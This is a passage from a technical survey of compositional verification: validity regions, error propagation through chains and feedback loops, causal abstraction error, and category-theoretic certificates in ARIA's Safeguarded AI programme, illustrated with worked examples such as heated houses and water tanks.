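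A person still has to check whether the derived assumption is realistic. Under the composite contract, the predicted clearance one second after a reading of 20 metres is between 15.5 and 18.5 metres. A car driving towards a stationary obstacle would therefore enter the excluded band between 15 and 20 metres, and it could not skip the band from further away. Pacti does not detect this because the contracts treat each new distance reading as an input from the environment and do not link it to the car's speed. Most of the numbers are illustrative, so the example is weak evidence about real braking systems. But it shows that a derived region can exclude ordinary operation, and that the tool can miss this when the contracts omit a link between variables.

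### Reachable sets and learned assumptions

For systems that change continuously, a program can compute a reachable set, which contains every state the system can reach from a given set of starting states. The composite is valid from those starting states if the reachable set stays inside every submodel's region. The heated house needs this method when the weather changes quickly. Suppose its walls and contents store 3 kWh of heat per degree. If the indoor temperature starts at 20 °C and the outdoor temperature drops to −4 °C, the house takes about 4.7 hours to cool to 18 °C with the pump at full power. The composite therefore stays valid through a shorter cold spell, even though −4 °C lies outside the region derived for settled temperatures.

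A reachable-set calculation covers many cases at once. If the house starts at 19 to 20 °C and the outdoor temperature is between −4 and 0 °C, the worst case is a start at 19 °C with −4 °C outside, in which case the house stays at or above 18 °C for about 2.6 hours. The worst case is harder to identify for most systems, and the program encloses the reachable states in a simpler shape that is somewhat too large.

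When a component has a finite number of states, a program can construct its weakest assumption directly or learn it by trial and error. To learn it, the program proposes an assumption, and a model checker looks for a case where the assumption holds but the system fails, or where the assumption forbids harmless behavior. The program uses each such case to correct its proposal.

### Cost, and regions that are too small

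Eliminating variables can be slow. Narter and colleagues needed less than a second for the braking example. But on a family of test problems with true-or-false variables, the time rose from 0.06 seconds for two eliminated variables to 27 seconds for six, and eight took more than 600 seconds. Problems with linear arithmetic took less than 0.8 seconds for up to eight variables. An assembled model of a hospital or a power grid could have thousands of interface variables. Composing the parts a few at a time limits how many variables the program has to eliminate at once, unless the parts are too densely connected.

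Programs therefore often replace an exact answer with a safe approximation. If the exact region is too complicated to compute or to write down, the program returns a smaller region inside it. For example, a program might simplify the heat pump's contract by using only its lowest maximum output, 5 kW at −10 °C. The condition for the house then becomes 0.3(18 − T) ≤ 5, which gives a region of about 1.3 to 15 °C instead of −1.5 to 15 °C. Everything in the smaller region is valid, but a user who needs the model at 0 °C would have to reject it. (The smaller region happens to lie inside the true region when the voltage drops, but only by luck.)

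A program that approximates the composite's assumptions and guarantees may strengthen the assumptions and weaken the guarantees, but not the reverse. When it composes several parts in sequence, each weakened guarantee becomes the basis for the next obligation, so the loss of precision can accumulate.

Narter and colleagues compared their approximations with a reference method in 16,000 cases and found no unsound result. Among the non-trivial problems, 78.6 per cent of the results were exact for weakening a formula, but only 35.3 per cent for strengthening one, the operation that produces assumptions. In one of their examples, the exact answer is a satisfiable condition, but the procedure returns "false", which means an empty region. This happens because the procedure examines only a limited number of steps forward from each moment, and the fact required for the exact answer comes from the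 step before.

There is an exact method for the true-or-false problems, based on automata. It was faster than the approximation when there were many variables to eliminate (7.8 seconds versus 137 for seven variables). But it took 62 seconds on a problem with five requirements that something keep happening, and more than 300 seconds with six, while the approximation took at most 0.36 seconds with up to eight. An empty or very small region may therefore result from the approximation, and a user can sometimes check this by running a slower method.

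### Deriving assumptions for neural components

A neural network that interprets camera images usually has no contract, because its builders trained it on examples and nobody can write down exactly what it should output for every image. Researchers therefore often derive requirements for the network from the rest of the system.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, do this for an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway. They separate the parts they can model, the controller and the aircraft's motion, from the camera and the network. Their algorithm first adds an error state that the system enters if the aircraft leaves the taxiway. It then works backwards to find the situations from which no network output could prevent the error. If the interface does not show whether the system is safe, the algorithm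 counts the situation as an error. Removing all these errors leaves the weakest assumption. When the assumption can refer to both true and estimated positions, the aircraft stays on the taxiway if and only if the network and camera satisfy it.

Proving that the network's estimates satisfy the assumption is infeasible, because the network is too large and nobody has an adequate model of the camera and the light. The researchers propose to monitor the assumption during operation instead. But the aircraft's true position is not available then, so the monitor can use only the network's estimates. The weakest assumption that uses estimates alone is stricter than one that also uses the true position, so the monitor may reject safe sequences. The guarantee still depends on the models of the controller and the aircraft.

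A contract of this kind is all-or-nothing. If the network sometimes violates it, the contract does not determine how likely an accident is. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, use probabilities instead. They measure how often the network makes each kind of error in a set of images and combine these frequencies with a model of the controller and the vehicle. This gives b, a list of the probabilities of failure from each starting state. If x lists the probabilities of starting in each state, the overall probability of failure is x · b, and the weakest condition that keeps it below a limit ε is

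x · b ≤ ε

Suppose an aircraft fails with probability 0.001 if it starts near the centre line and 0.05 if it starts near the edge. To keep the overall failure probability at or below 0.01, it can start near the edge at most about 18 per cent of the time.

The frequencies depend heavily on conditions. TaxiNet, a network for taxiing aircraft, estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of bright images but only 53.87 per cent of dark ones. Watson and colleagues therefore build a separate model for each lighting condition and multiply the results when one condition follows another. An expert has to list the conditions in advance and supply representative images for each. If fog is not on the list, the method has the same problem as the house without voltage.

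Formal proof can cover part of this work. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) starts from the safety property of the whole system and derives a specification for the network. One proof then shows that the network meets the specification, and another shows that the system is safe with any network that meets it. Users write the specification once in a language called Vehicle, which translates it for both the network solver and the theorem prover. This reduces the risk that the two proofs use different versions of the specification, but it cannot ensure that the specification describes the camera's real surroundings.

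For networks that process camera images, the evidence about the network is usually statistical. *Perception contracts* bound the errors of a vision system tightly enough to prove that, for example, a car stays in its lane. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), researchers test on data whether the real vision system respects such a contract, because the system and its dependence on the environment are too complex to analyse. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) represents the uncertainty about the network with confidence intervals, verifies the system for all values in those intervals, and then measures how well the assumptions hold in the deployed system. If the lighting during deployment differs from that in the original data, the proof about the intervals remains correct, but the error rates measured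 in deployment may fall outside them.

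## How errors grow through couplings and feedback

Under a contract, a submodel is either valid or invalid, but errors can grow even while every submodel stays inside its validity region. To bound the composite's error, an engineer needs to know each submodel's own error and its gain. A submodel's own error is the largest error it makes when its input is correct, and its gain is the largest factor by which it can enlarge an error in its input.

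### Chains

Suppose the first submodel's own error is at most d₁, and the second has an own error of at most d₂ and a gain of g₂. The second submodel receives an input that is off by up to d₁, which shifts its output by at most g₂d₁. With the correct input it would still be off by up to d₂. The total error e therefore satisfies

e ≤ d₂ + g₂d₁

For the earlier sensor and the device that multiplies by 10, this bound equals the actual error, 1.0. A third submodel multiplies everything before it by its own gain:

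e ≤ d₃ + g₃d₂ + g₃g₂d₁

In a chain of ten submodels that each add an error of 0.1, the total error stays below 0.2 if every gain is 0.5. It can reach 1.0 if every gain is 1, and 102.3 if every gain is 2.

This calculation uses the gain of the second submodel, which its builder can work out from the equations. However, d₂ must hold at the true value of the interface variable, which the simulation does not contain. The engineer can instead use d₂ at the simulated value, but then the calculation needs the gain of the real device, which somebody has to measure. The formula gives no limit for a device without a finite gain, such as the alarm that sounds above a reading of 5.

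### Loops and the small-gain condition

When two submodels feed each other, each one's error depends on the other's:

e₁ ≤ d₁ + g₁e₂ and e₂ ≤ d₂ + g₂e₁

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives

e₁ ≤ d₁ + g₁d₂ + g₁g₂e₁

(1 − g₁g₂)e₁ ≤ d₁ + g₁d₂

If g₁g₂ is below 1, dividing by 1 − g₁g₂ gives

e₁ ≤ (d₁ + g₁d₂)/(1 − g₁g₂)

The requirement that g₁g₂ be below 1 is the small-gain condition. If it fails, the inequalities permit an error of any size. Even when it holds, the bound can be far larger than the submodels' own errors. With d₁ = d₂ = 0.1, it grows as follows:

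| Both gains | Product of the gains | Bound on e₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.9025 | 2.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.9801 | 10.0 |

Near the limit, a small mistake in the gains causes a large mistake in the error bound. If an engineer measures both gains as 0.9 when they are 0.95, the calculated bound will be half the error that can occur.

The algebra also assumes that both errors are finite, which is easy to justify if each submodel responds one step later and the errors start at zero. With gains of 0.5, the bounds for successive steps are 0.1, 0.15, 0.175 and so on, approaching 0.2 without exceeding it. As Rungger and Zamani (2015) point out in *Compositional Construction of Approximate Abstractions of Interconnected Control Systems*, the small-gain condition always holds when there is no feedback, just as assume-guarantee reasoning is always correct when no assumptions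 are circular.

A loop can violate the condition and still be accurate. Suppose one component computes u = r − 2v from an outside signal r, the other computes v = 2u, and a solver finds values that satisfy both equations. The product of the gains is 4. If each component's model is off by up to 0.1, the error in u is at most (0.1 + 0.2)/5 = 0.06, below the 0.1 limit for each component alone, because the feedback has the opposite sign to the error and cancels most of it. If the components instead exchanged values with a delay, each trip around the loop would multiply an error by −4, and the error would grow without limit.

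Ponomarev (2026), in *Compositional Small-Gain and Small-Phase Stability Analysis*, accounts for timing in linear systems. A loop passes his test if, at every frequency, either the product of the gains is below 1 or the combined phase shift (how far the components' outputs lead or lag their inputs in total) is less than 180 degrees. His theorems are about stability, but the difference between two runs of a linear system obeys the same equations as the runs themselves, so the same gains also limit how errors spread.

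Ponomarev's method builds up a large system from small groups of components. Gains multiply in series and add in parallel, and a loop of two components with gains γ₁ and γ₂ has a gain of at most 1/(1/γ₁ − γ₂). If both components have gains of 0.9, the loop's gain can be as high as 4.7. When this loop is part of a larger one, the other component needs a gain below about 0.21 to pass the small-gain test. Phase shifts are harder to combine, and he has to track six quantities for each component. Not every wiring can be built up this way, though redrawing the diagram sometimes helps.

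### How an error moves the edge of the region

An error in an interface variable also reduces the range of conditions in which the next submodel is valid. In the heated house, the occupant model needs an indoor temperature of at least 18 °C. If the predicted indoor temperature can be wrong by 1 °C, the prediction has to be at least 19 °C to make sure of this. The condition on the outdoor temperature T becomes

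0.3(19 − T) ≤ 6 + 0.1T

T ≥ −0.75

The lower limit of the derived region moves from −1.5 to −0.75 °C. An error of 2 °C moves it to 0 °C. With any larger error the region is empty, because the thermostat keeps the predicted temperature at or below 20 °C. This assumes the error persists while the thermostat is in control, for example because its sensor reads too high. A contract includes this safety margin only if its guarantee applies to the true temperature rather than the predicted one.

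The error bound and the region depend on each other. The values of d and g hold only while the interface variables stay inside the submodels' regions, and a large enough error can push those variables out. As with circular contracts, an engineer can resolve this dependence by induction over time, provided that the error bounds at each step keep every variable inside its region at the next step.

### Approximate simulation relations

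A safety guarantee usually concerns a long run of a system, during which small errors could accumulate. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, developed a way to show that they do not. Their method pairs states of the system with states of its model. The pairing is an approximate simulation relation with precision ε if two conditions hold for every pair:

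- The observed outputs of the two states differ by at most ε.
- For every step the system can take, the model can take a step with the same label that leads to another pair.

If every starting state of the system also has a partner among the model's starting states, then every run of the system has a matching run of the model that stays within ε of it forever. Setting ε to zero gives the older, exact notion of simulation from computer science.

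For example, suppose the difference between a room's temperature and the outside temperature halves every hour, except for a disturbance of up to 0.1 °C that the model omits. We pair each room temperature with every model temperature within 0.2 °C of it. After an hour, the gap between two paired temperatures has shrunk to at most 0.1 °C and the disturbance has added at most 0.1 °C, so they are still within 0.2 °C of each other. If the room lost no heat, the gap would not shrink and the disturbances could add up, so no fixed precision would work.

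A safety proof requires that the model can match everything the system can do. If only the reverse holds, the system may do something that no run of the model resembles. If both directions hold for the same pairing, the relation is an approximate bisimulation.

To transfer a safety proof from the model to the system, the verifier enlarges the set of unsafe states by the precision ε. If the room must stay below 30 °C and the precision is 0.2 °C, the verifier must prove that the model stays below 29.8 °C. Precisions add when one model approximates another, so a simplified model within 0.3 °C of the first is within 0.5 °C of the room.

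Girard and Pappas also proved that combining approximate models gives an approximation of the combined system. But in their form of composition, the components coordinate through shared labels, which must match exactly. One component's slightly wrong output never becomes another's input, so their result includes no gain.

The proof depends on comparing whole runs of the system and the model, and it fails if only the sets of outputs they can reach are compared. Suppose two traffic lights at a crossing are both green on even-numbered steps and red on odd-numbered steps, but the model reverses this pattern for the second light. Each light's model still reaches exactly the right outputs, red and green. However, the combined model never shows both lights green, while at the real crossing both are green on every other step.

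### Networks that exchange quantities

Gains matter again when components exchange numbers that may be slightly wrong. Belamfedel Alaoui, Saharsh and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems*, proved that if each component's model has precision ε, the network's model can have precision 2ε. The components must be incrementally stable, meaning that two runs with the same inputs converge whatever their starting states. They must also respond weakly to one another. Suppose that half of any difference in a component's state remains after each step, and that the models match their inputs exactly. Under the theorem's inequality, a change of 1 in a neighbour's output may then shift the component's next state by at most 0.125. Over many steps, these shifts add up to a gain of 0.25, whereas the small-gain condition for a loop of two equal components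 allows any gain below 1. The theorem is stricter partly because it establishes a bisimulation, which a safety proof does not need.

A one-way result credited to Saoud and colleagues needs no stability or gain condition. The modeller loosens the interfaces so that each submodel may receive any value within a set distance of what its neighbour sends. The loosened model then covers everything the real network can do. Proving properties of the loosened model can still be difficult, because in a high-gain loop its possible runs may spread so widely that some are unsafe.

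Rungger and Zamani bound a component's output error using simulation functions, which are related to the Lyapunov functions engineers use to prove stability. The bound has three terms. The first comes from the initial mismatch and fades with time, the second grows with the difference between the inputs that the component and its simplified model receive from their neighbours, and the third grows with the strength of the control signal applied to the simplified model. A simplified model that is accurate under gentle control can therefore be inaccurate under aggressive control, even from the same starting state.

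For systems with random noise, Lavaei, Soudjani and colleagues (2017), in *Compositional Abstractions of Interconnected Discrete-Time Stochastic Control Systems*, limit the probability that the error ever exceeds a given size within T steps. In their example, four components with 25 variables each feed one another, and a model with one variable replaces each component. The coupling strength is 0.88 and the rate at which differences decay is 0.98, so the network satisfies their small-gain condition with little to spare. If everything starts at zero, the probability that the error stays below 1 for T steps is at least

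(1 − 0.01)ᵀ

For 10 steps this is about 90 per cent, for 100 steps 37 per cent, and for 1,000 steps almost zero. A user who needs 90 per cent over 1,000 steps has to accept an error of up to 10. These percentages are lower limits, and the real network may do much better. *Compositional (In)Finite Abstractions for Large-Scale Interconnected Stochastic Systems* (2018) relaxed the small-gain condition to cover components whose gains do not grow in proportion to the size of the input.

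### Errors between causal models

Many world models predict probabilities instead of single values, and a user may want to know what happens if somebody changes part of the system. A causal model gives the probabilities of all the variables both when nobody interferes and when somebody intervenes, which means setting one or more variables from outside.

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, measure how much accuracy is lost when a simpler causal model replaces a detailed one. They translate each intervention in the simple model into the detailed model, compute the resulting probabilities there, and translate those back. They calculate the distance between these probabilities and the ones the simple model predicts. The abstraction error is the largest such distance over all interventions.

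Their distance is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how easily an observer could tell from a sample which of two distributions it came from. With this distance, they proved that errors at most add up. If f is the step from a detailed model to a simpler one, and g is a further step to an even simpler one, then

error(f then g) ≤ error(f) + error(g)

A common alternative, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, has no such bound. Rischel and Weichwald show this with a room that has two air conditioners, each with 100 settings. The first simplification removes one air conditioner's influence on the temperature, and the second removes the other's. With both set to 100, the divergence is 0.22 for the first step and 0.39 for the second, but 1.52 between the original model and the final one. The original model gives a 39 per cent chance that the temperature exceeds the lowest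 value on its scale, and the final model gives 0.01 per cent. With the Jensen–Shannon distance, the errors are 0.20 and 0.22 for the two steps and 0.37 between the original and final models.

This example also shows that interventions can make a rare failure common. If the two settings vary independently and at random, both are at 100 only once in 10,000 observations on average, so a team that compared the models with ordinary records would hardly ever see the failure. But a person or an AI system that controls the air conditioners can set both to 100 every day.

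Intervening on an interface variable can also expose errors that cancel each other, as in the earlier case where the sensor's model adds 1 and the next model subtracts it. If a tester sets the reading to 5 by hand, the real second device returns 5 and its model returns 4.

Rischel and Weichwald's bound also covers two stages in series, and it contains no gains because further processing never makes two distributions easier to tell apart. However, the distance it uses ignores the size of an error. A sensor model that is always off by 0.1 is perfectly distinguishable from a noise-free sensor, so its error is 1, the maximum, and would still be 1 if the model were off by 50. A distance such as the Wasserstein distance reflects size, but then errors simply add only if no stage has a gain above 1. The theorem also covers only models with finitely many values and no feedback loops.

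The detailed model may itself be wrong about reality. Rischel and Weichwald describe a game that could in principle measure this error. One player chooses an intervention, then flips a coin to decide whether to carry it out in the real world or sample from the model. The other sees the result and estimates the probability that it is real. The better an ideal guesser can score, the larger the model's error. If the detailed model is at distance 0.1 from reality and the simplification adds at most 0.2, the simple model is within 0.3 of reality and needs no experiments of its own. But the game must cover every intervention that matters, because the bound depends on the one with the largest error.

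In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested whether interventions are needed to detect a mismatch between a system and its explanation. They took ten simulated systems with agreed explanations, created mismatches by altering either the systems or the explanations, and checked whether more than thirty measures could detect them. Only measures based on interventions did so reliably, and only when they also varied the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. The researchers' own measure passed every test and could give a stable result with as few as 30 sampled interventions.

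That number is encouraging for everyday use but not for rare failures. Thirty random settings of the two air conditioners would have only about a 0.3 per cent chance of including the bad one. Varying the omitted parts is also easier in a simulation, where the researchers have a list of them, than in the heated house, where nobody would have thought to vary the supply voltage.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) defines a stricter relation for exact models, in which each mechanism of the simple model must correspond to a specific arrangement of mechanisms in the detailed one. This relation would suit a world model whose parts different teams replace over time, but its conditions do not yet allow for error.

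### Probabilities and shared causes

Tests often show only that a submodel is within its tolerance most of the time. Suppose a composite needs ten submodels to be within tolerance at once, and each one is in 95 per cent of cases. By the union bound, the probability that at least one fails is no more than the sum of the ten failure probabilities, which is 50 per cent. The composite is therefore valid at least half the time, however the failures are related. If the failures are independent, it is valid about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). That figure is too high if the submodels tend to fail at different times, for example because one fails in frost and another in heat. If no two ever fail together, the composite is valid exactly 50 per cent of the time.

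A shared cause makes this composite valid more often, because the failures coincide. If all ten submodels fail on the same days, the composite is valid 95 per cent of the time. But shared causes are dangerous when one component is meant to back up another. Suppose a car stops if either of two sensors detects a pedestrian, and each sensor misses 1 per cent of pedestrians. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 cases. Suppose instead that 1 per cent of encounters happen in fog, where each sensor misses half the pedestrians, that each misses about 0.5 per cent in clear weather, and that the misses are independent within each kind of weather. Each sensor still misses about 1 per cent overall, but both miss the same pedestrian in about 0.25 per cent of cases, which is 25 times as often. Without information about how the misses are related, the only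 guarantee is that both sensors miss the same pedestrian in at most 1 per cent of cases.

The combined error also depends on whether the submodels' errors share a cause. If ten independent errors each have a typical size of 0.1 and are as often positive as negative, their sum has a typical size of about 0.32. If all ten submodels use the same faulty weather data, the errors can have the same sign and add up to 1.0.

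Dalrymple and colleagues multiply probabilities over time to get (1 − ε)ⁿ, the chance that a model makes no errors in n steps. This is correct even if errors are not independent, provided that the chance of an error at each step, given no earlier errors, is at most ε. An average error rate from test data may not meet this condition. If ε is an average of one in a thousand, the formula gives a 37 per cent chance of no errors over 1,000 steps, but the union bound guarantees only that the chance is at least zero.

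Lavaei and colleagues' bound requires less information about dependence between components. It adds up the average effect of the noise in each component, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the terms are related. But the noise has to be independent from one step to the next. A gust of wind that briefly shakes four components is compatible with this assumption, but a cold spell that lasts for many steps violates it.

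Someone who knows the shared cause can calculate separately for each of its values, as Watson and colleagues did with lighting conditions. In the car example, this means one calculation for fog and one for clear weather.

### Finding the numbers

Each bound requires different information:

| Bound | What one has to know |
|---|---|
| Chain | Each submodel's own error and gain |
| Loop | The same, with a product of gains below 1 |
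| Approximate simulation | A pairing of states that every step preserves |
| Noisy network | The noise per step, the coupling strengths and the time horizon |
| Causal abstraction error | A detailed reference model and the effects of every intervention |
| Union bound | Each submodel's probability of failure |
| Multiplication | The same, and that the failures are independent |

The user chooses the time horizon, and validation tests usually provide some estimate of a submodel's own error or its probability of failure. Gains are less often available, because validity descriptions and frames usually leave them out. If a submodel has simple equations, anyone with access to the equations can calculate its gain, but there may be no agreed way to measure the gain of a model of how people behave. Dependence is the hardest to estimate, because testing submodels separately produces no data on whether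 they fail together.

Recent work tries to estimate the missing numbers from measurements. *From Formal Methods to Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Unknown Large-Scale Networks* (2025) uses noisy data to derive a certificate for each component, whose equations are unknown. It then uses a small-gain condition to combine these into a certificate that the whole network is safe for unlimited time. According to the survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), earlier compositional methods of this kind could not handle noisy data.

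*Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025) does not require knowledge of which components are connected, but it does require Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change between measured points. Finite data cannot supply such a limit without further assumptions. If someone tests the alarm only at readings of 4 and 6, its output changes from 0 to 1 over a distance of 2, which suggests a gain of 0.5. The true gain is infinite, so relying on this estimate would let a loop that includes the alarm pass a small-gain test it should fail.

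## Category-theoretic composition in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Most of the bounds above cover one kind of model, but an assembled world model usually mixes several. A model of a power grid needs differential equations for the currents, discrete states for the switches and probabilities for the weather. The Safeguarded AI programme, which has a budget of £59 million, pays mathematicians to develop a single language for writing, joining and checking all these kinds of model. Much of their work uses category theory.

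### What the programme asked for

In its April 2024 call for theory proposals, ARIA listed the kinds of model that the language should represent, including Petri nets, differential equations, causal models and Markov processes (random systems whose next state depends only on the current one). The language should also let models of different kinds combine by switching between regimes, sharing a boundary on which they must agree, and feeding the output of one into another.

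The language should also let people state and prove how two models of the same thing relate. The call lists exact simulation, approximation within a bounded distance, and sound abstraction, in which a simpler model allows everything the detailed model can do, and possibly more.

ARIA's most ambitious goal was to combine models of every process critical to protecting humanity from catastrophic risks into one composite. A network of AI systems would use this composite to check that other AI systems, and one another, keep the risk of catastrophe below an agreed limit. Nobody could test the whole composite in advance, so any claim about its validity region would have to be based mainly on its parts.

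Dalrymple (2024) argued in *Programme Discussion Report* that Modelica and other existing languages for simulating real systems are inadequate for writing probabilistic models and tracking their versions. He hoped that category theory could do for modelling what relational algebra did for databases after 1970. Category theory describes how things combine without fixing what they are, which suits a language for many kinds of model.

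ARIA rewrote the programme's thesis in May 2026. AI had progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from fine-tuning machine-learning models to building tools for modelling and proof. It also judged that countries were less likely to agree soon to let powerful AI act only through verified "gatekeepers", and shifted its focus to making society more resilient. Cybersecurity became the first application, with energy, transport and medical devices to follow as the tools mature. The programme ends in late 2027, and its theory projects are meant to deliver a definition of the modelling languages with "a library of composability results". Such a library could list which properties of the parts carry over to the whole, and under what conditions.

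### Systems and couplings as lenses

The basic building block in much of this work is the Moore machine. It has a set of states S, a set of inputs A, a set of outputs O and two functions:

v: S → O

u: S × A → S

The view v gives the output that each state exposes to other systems. The update u gives the next state from the current state and an input. For example, suppose the temperature of the water in a tank moves every minute halfway towards that of the incoming water. If the tank is at b °C and the incoming water is at a °C, the tank's current output is b and its next state is (a + b)/2. The temperature of a downstream pump's casing also moves every minute halfway towards that of the water it receives.

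A wiring diagram shows which outputs feed which inputs. Mathematically, it is a pair of functions called a lens. One function, w, turns the parts' outputs into the output of the whole. The other, w♯, works out each part's input from the parts' outputs and the input of the whole. If m is the temperature of the water leaving the tank, p is the temperature of the pump's casing, and users see only p, then

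w(m, p) = p

w♯(m, p, a) = (a, m)

The second line means that the tank receives the outside water at temperature a and the pump receives the tank's water at temperature m.

A Moore machine has the same shape as a wiring diagram, because one of its functions passes information outwards and the other passes it inwards. It is therefore a lens too, and joining machines amounts to composing lenses. If s stands for the states of all the parts together, the composite has the output w(v(s)) and the next state

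u(s, w♯(v(s), a))

Computing a step means reading the parts' outputs, using the wiring to find each part's inputs, and updating every part. The coupling is a separate mathematical object, so people can store it, compare versions of it and prove things about it.

The same scheme covers other kinds of model if u returns something other than a single next state. The machine is nondeterministic if u returns a set of possible next states, a Markov process if u returns a probability distribution, and a system of differential equations if u returns a rate of change.

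### Maps between systems

*Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) builds a general theory on this idea. Many earlier theories described how systems combine but could not relate systems with different interfaces. Libkind and Myers add maps, which translate the states and interface of one system into those of another so that the two systems' states keep corresponding as they change. A map can express that one model simulates another or is a coarser version of it. A trajectory is also a map, from a clock into the system.

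Their theory uses a double category, a structure with two kinds of arrow, which here stand for couplings and maps. Squares between the arrows record when a map and a coupling are compatible. If a team replaces each detailed submodel with a coarser one, every replacement comes with a map, and the maps agree at the interfaces, then the coarse composite is a correct coarse version of the detailed composite, and the team doesn't have to compare the two directly.

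The paper covers three families of systems: those that feed one another, those that share variables, and those, such as Petri nets, that are joined at matching points. It does not treat switching between regimes as a separate family. A modeller who wants to couple a Petri net to a differential equation must first translate both into one family, and the theory provides general methods for doing so.

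Libkind and Myers use the term "compositionality theorem" for a method that derives facts about a composite from facts about its parts and their coupling. They acknowledge that the parts do not always determine everything the composite does. One can still often derive some of its behaviour, as with the hospital doors, and then study the difference between that and its full behaviour.

### A certificate for the wiring

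Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, attach contracts to these machines. A certificate for a machine consists of a property φ of its state, an assumption α about its input and a guarantee γ about its output. It is valid if two implications hold:

φ(s) and α(a) ⇒ φ(u(s, a))

φ(s) ⇒ γ(v(s))

The first line means that a machine in a safe state stays safe for another step if its input meets the assumption. The second means that its output meets the guarantee in every safe state. By induction, a machine that starts in a safe state remains safe as long as its inputs meet the assumption.

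In the example, the tank's safe property is that its temperature is at most 55 °C, and the same limit applies to its incoming water and its output. The certificate is valid because the average of two numbers that are at most 55 is also at most 55. The pump has a similar certificate with a limit of 60 °C.

These two certificates do not yet establish anything about the pair. The wiring diagram needs its own certificate, which also has two conditions:

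- The parts' guarantees and the assumption of the whole must together imply every part's assumption.
- The parts' guarantees must imply the guarantee of the whole.

Suppose the composite assumes incoming water of at most 55 °C and guarantees a casing temperature of at most 60 °C. The tank has the same assumption as the composite, and the pump has the same guarantee. The tank guarantees water of at most 55 °C, which satisfies the pump's assumption of at most 60 °C. Capucci and Myers prove that valid certificates for all the parts and for the wiring give a valid certificate for the composite.

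Suppose somebody replaces the pump with one that tolerates only 50 °C. Both machines still have valid certificates, but the wiring does not, because the tank's guarantee of at most 55 °C does not imply at most 50 °C. The tank also has a valid certificate with 50 in place of 55, and using it repairs the proof. The composite then requires incoming water of at most 50 °C and a tank that starts at 50 °C or below. The validity region is now smaller, and the engineer had to write down the new limit to complete the proof.

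The set-based contract rule calculates the weakest assumption for the composite, whereas here somebody proposes an assumption and then proves that it is sufficient. However, circular reasoning is sound here because a Moore machine's output depends only on its current state. An input can therefore affect the output one step later at the earliest, which is the delay the induction needs. In the earlier loop, normal voltage depended on a low draw and a low draw depended on normal voltage. If the network and the houses each have a valid certificate and start in safe states, that loop stays safe.

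### Passing a certificate to a more detailed model

Under another rule, if a simple model has a certificate and a detailed model maps to it, the detailed model has a certificate too. To obtain it, one translates the detailed model's states, inputs and outputs into those of the simple model and checks the original properties on them.

For example, suppose a detailed model of the tank divides the water into 100 layers, each of which moves halfway towards the incoming temperature every minute. The average of the layers then does the same, so taking the average is a map to the simple tank model. The certificate carries over to the detailed model, but only as a statement about the average, so the top layer could be at 58 °C if other layers are cooler. If the pump draws water from the top, the inherited guarantee is about the wrong quantity and cannot be used in the wiring certificate.

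The map must also match exactly at every step. If heat leaking through the wall made the average drift by a tenth of a degree, taking the average would no longer be a map and the rule would not apply. Girard and Pappas's approximate relations allow such a difference, which matters because simplified engineering models are rarely exact.

### Stability with slack

Capucci and Myers also treat differential equations, for which they certify input-to-state stability instead of fixed limits. This means roughly that a disturbed system returns towards equilibrium, and stays within a bounded distance of it if the disturbance is bounded. Engineers prove this stability with a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the system is from equilibrium and decreases unless the disturbance is large enough to prevent it.

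Suppose x is the difference between a room's temperature and its set point, and a is an outside disturbance, with

dx/dt = −x + a

Take x² as the Lyapunov function. Its rate of change is 2x(a − x), and since 2ax is never more than a² + x²,

d(x²)/dt ≤ a² − x²

So x² shrinks whenever x is larger than the disturbance. The term a² plays the part of the assumption.

Now let this room affect a second room, whose deviation y follows dy/dt = −y + gx, where g is the gain. The same steps give

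d(y²)/dt ≤ g²x² − y²

Write V for x² + y². Adding the two inequalities gives

dV/dt ≤ a² − V + g²x² ≤ a² − (1 − g²)V

The coupling cancels a fraction g² of the decay that keeps V small. Capucci and Myers call the function that bounds this loss the slack, and the wiring certificate must include it. With a gain of g = 0.5, the slack is 0.25V, which leaves 0.75V of decay, so the pair is provably stable.

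In their notation, the condition for joining two systems in sequence is that the slack κ, applied to the first system's guarantee γ₁, is at least the second system's assumption α₂:

κ(γ₁) ≥ α₂

(The paper prints α₁ here, but the indices appear to be swapped, because the purpose of the condition is to cover what the second system assumes about its input.)

With a gain of 2 the slack is 4V, more than the whole decay, and the calculation proves nothing. The pair is stable all the same, since the first room settles regardless of the second. One can prove this by giving the first room more weight. With V = 8x² + y², the result is

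dV/dt ≤ 8a² − 0.5V

However, the disturbance term is then eight times as large, which loosens the bound on the final deviation. In a feedback loop, increasing the weight on one room makes the condition for the other room harder to meet. Suitable weights for both exist only if the loop satisfies the small-gain condition.

Slacks add up, so a model assembled in many small steps could fail a check that it would pass if assembled all at once. Suppose a team joins five rooms in a chain, one at a time, with a gain of 0.5 at each join. Each of the four joins has a slack of 0.25V, so the total is V and no decay remains. A single wiring diagram for the same five rooms needs a slack of only 0.25V.

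Capucci and Myers had to construct this version separately because it does not follow from the general theory, partly because an ordinary lens has no component for slack. Each new way of measuring error may therefore need its own construction before it can be added to the library of composability results.

### Random parts

When two random machines run side by side, Capucci and Myers's framework multiplies their probabilities, and so treats the chance events in each step as independent. A cold spell that affects both machines has to be modelled as an explicit input or a further component. Otherwise the composite will wrongly treat its effects on the two machines as independent, as in the earlier example of two sensors in fog.

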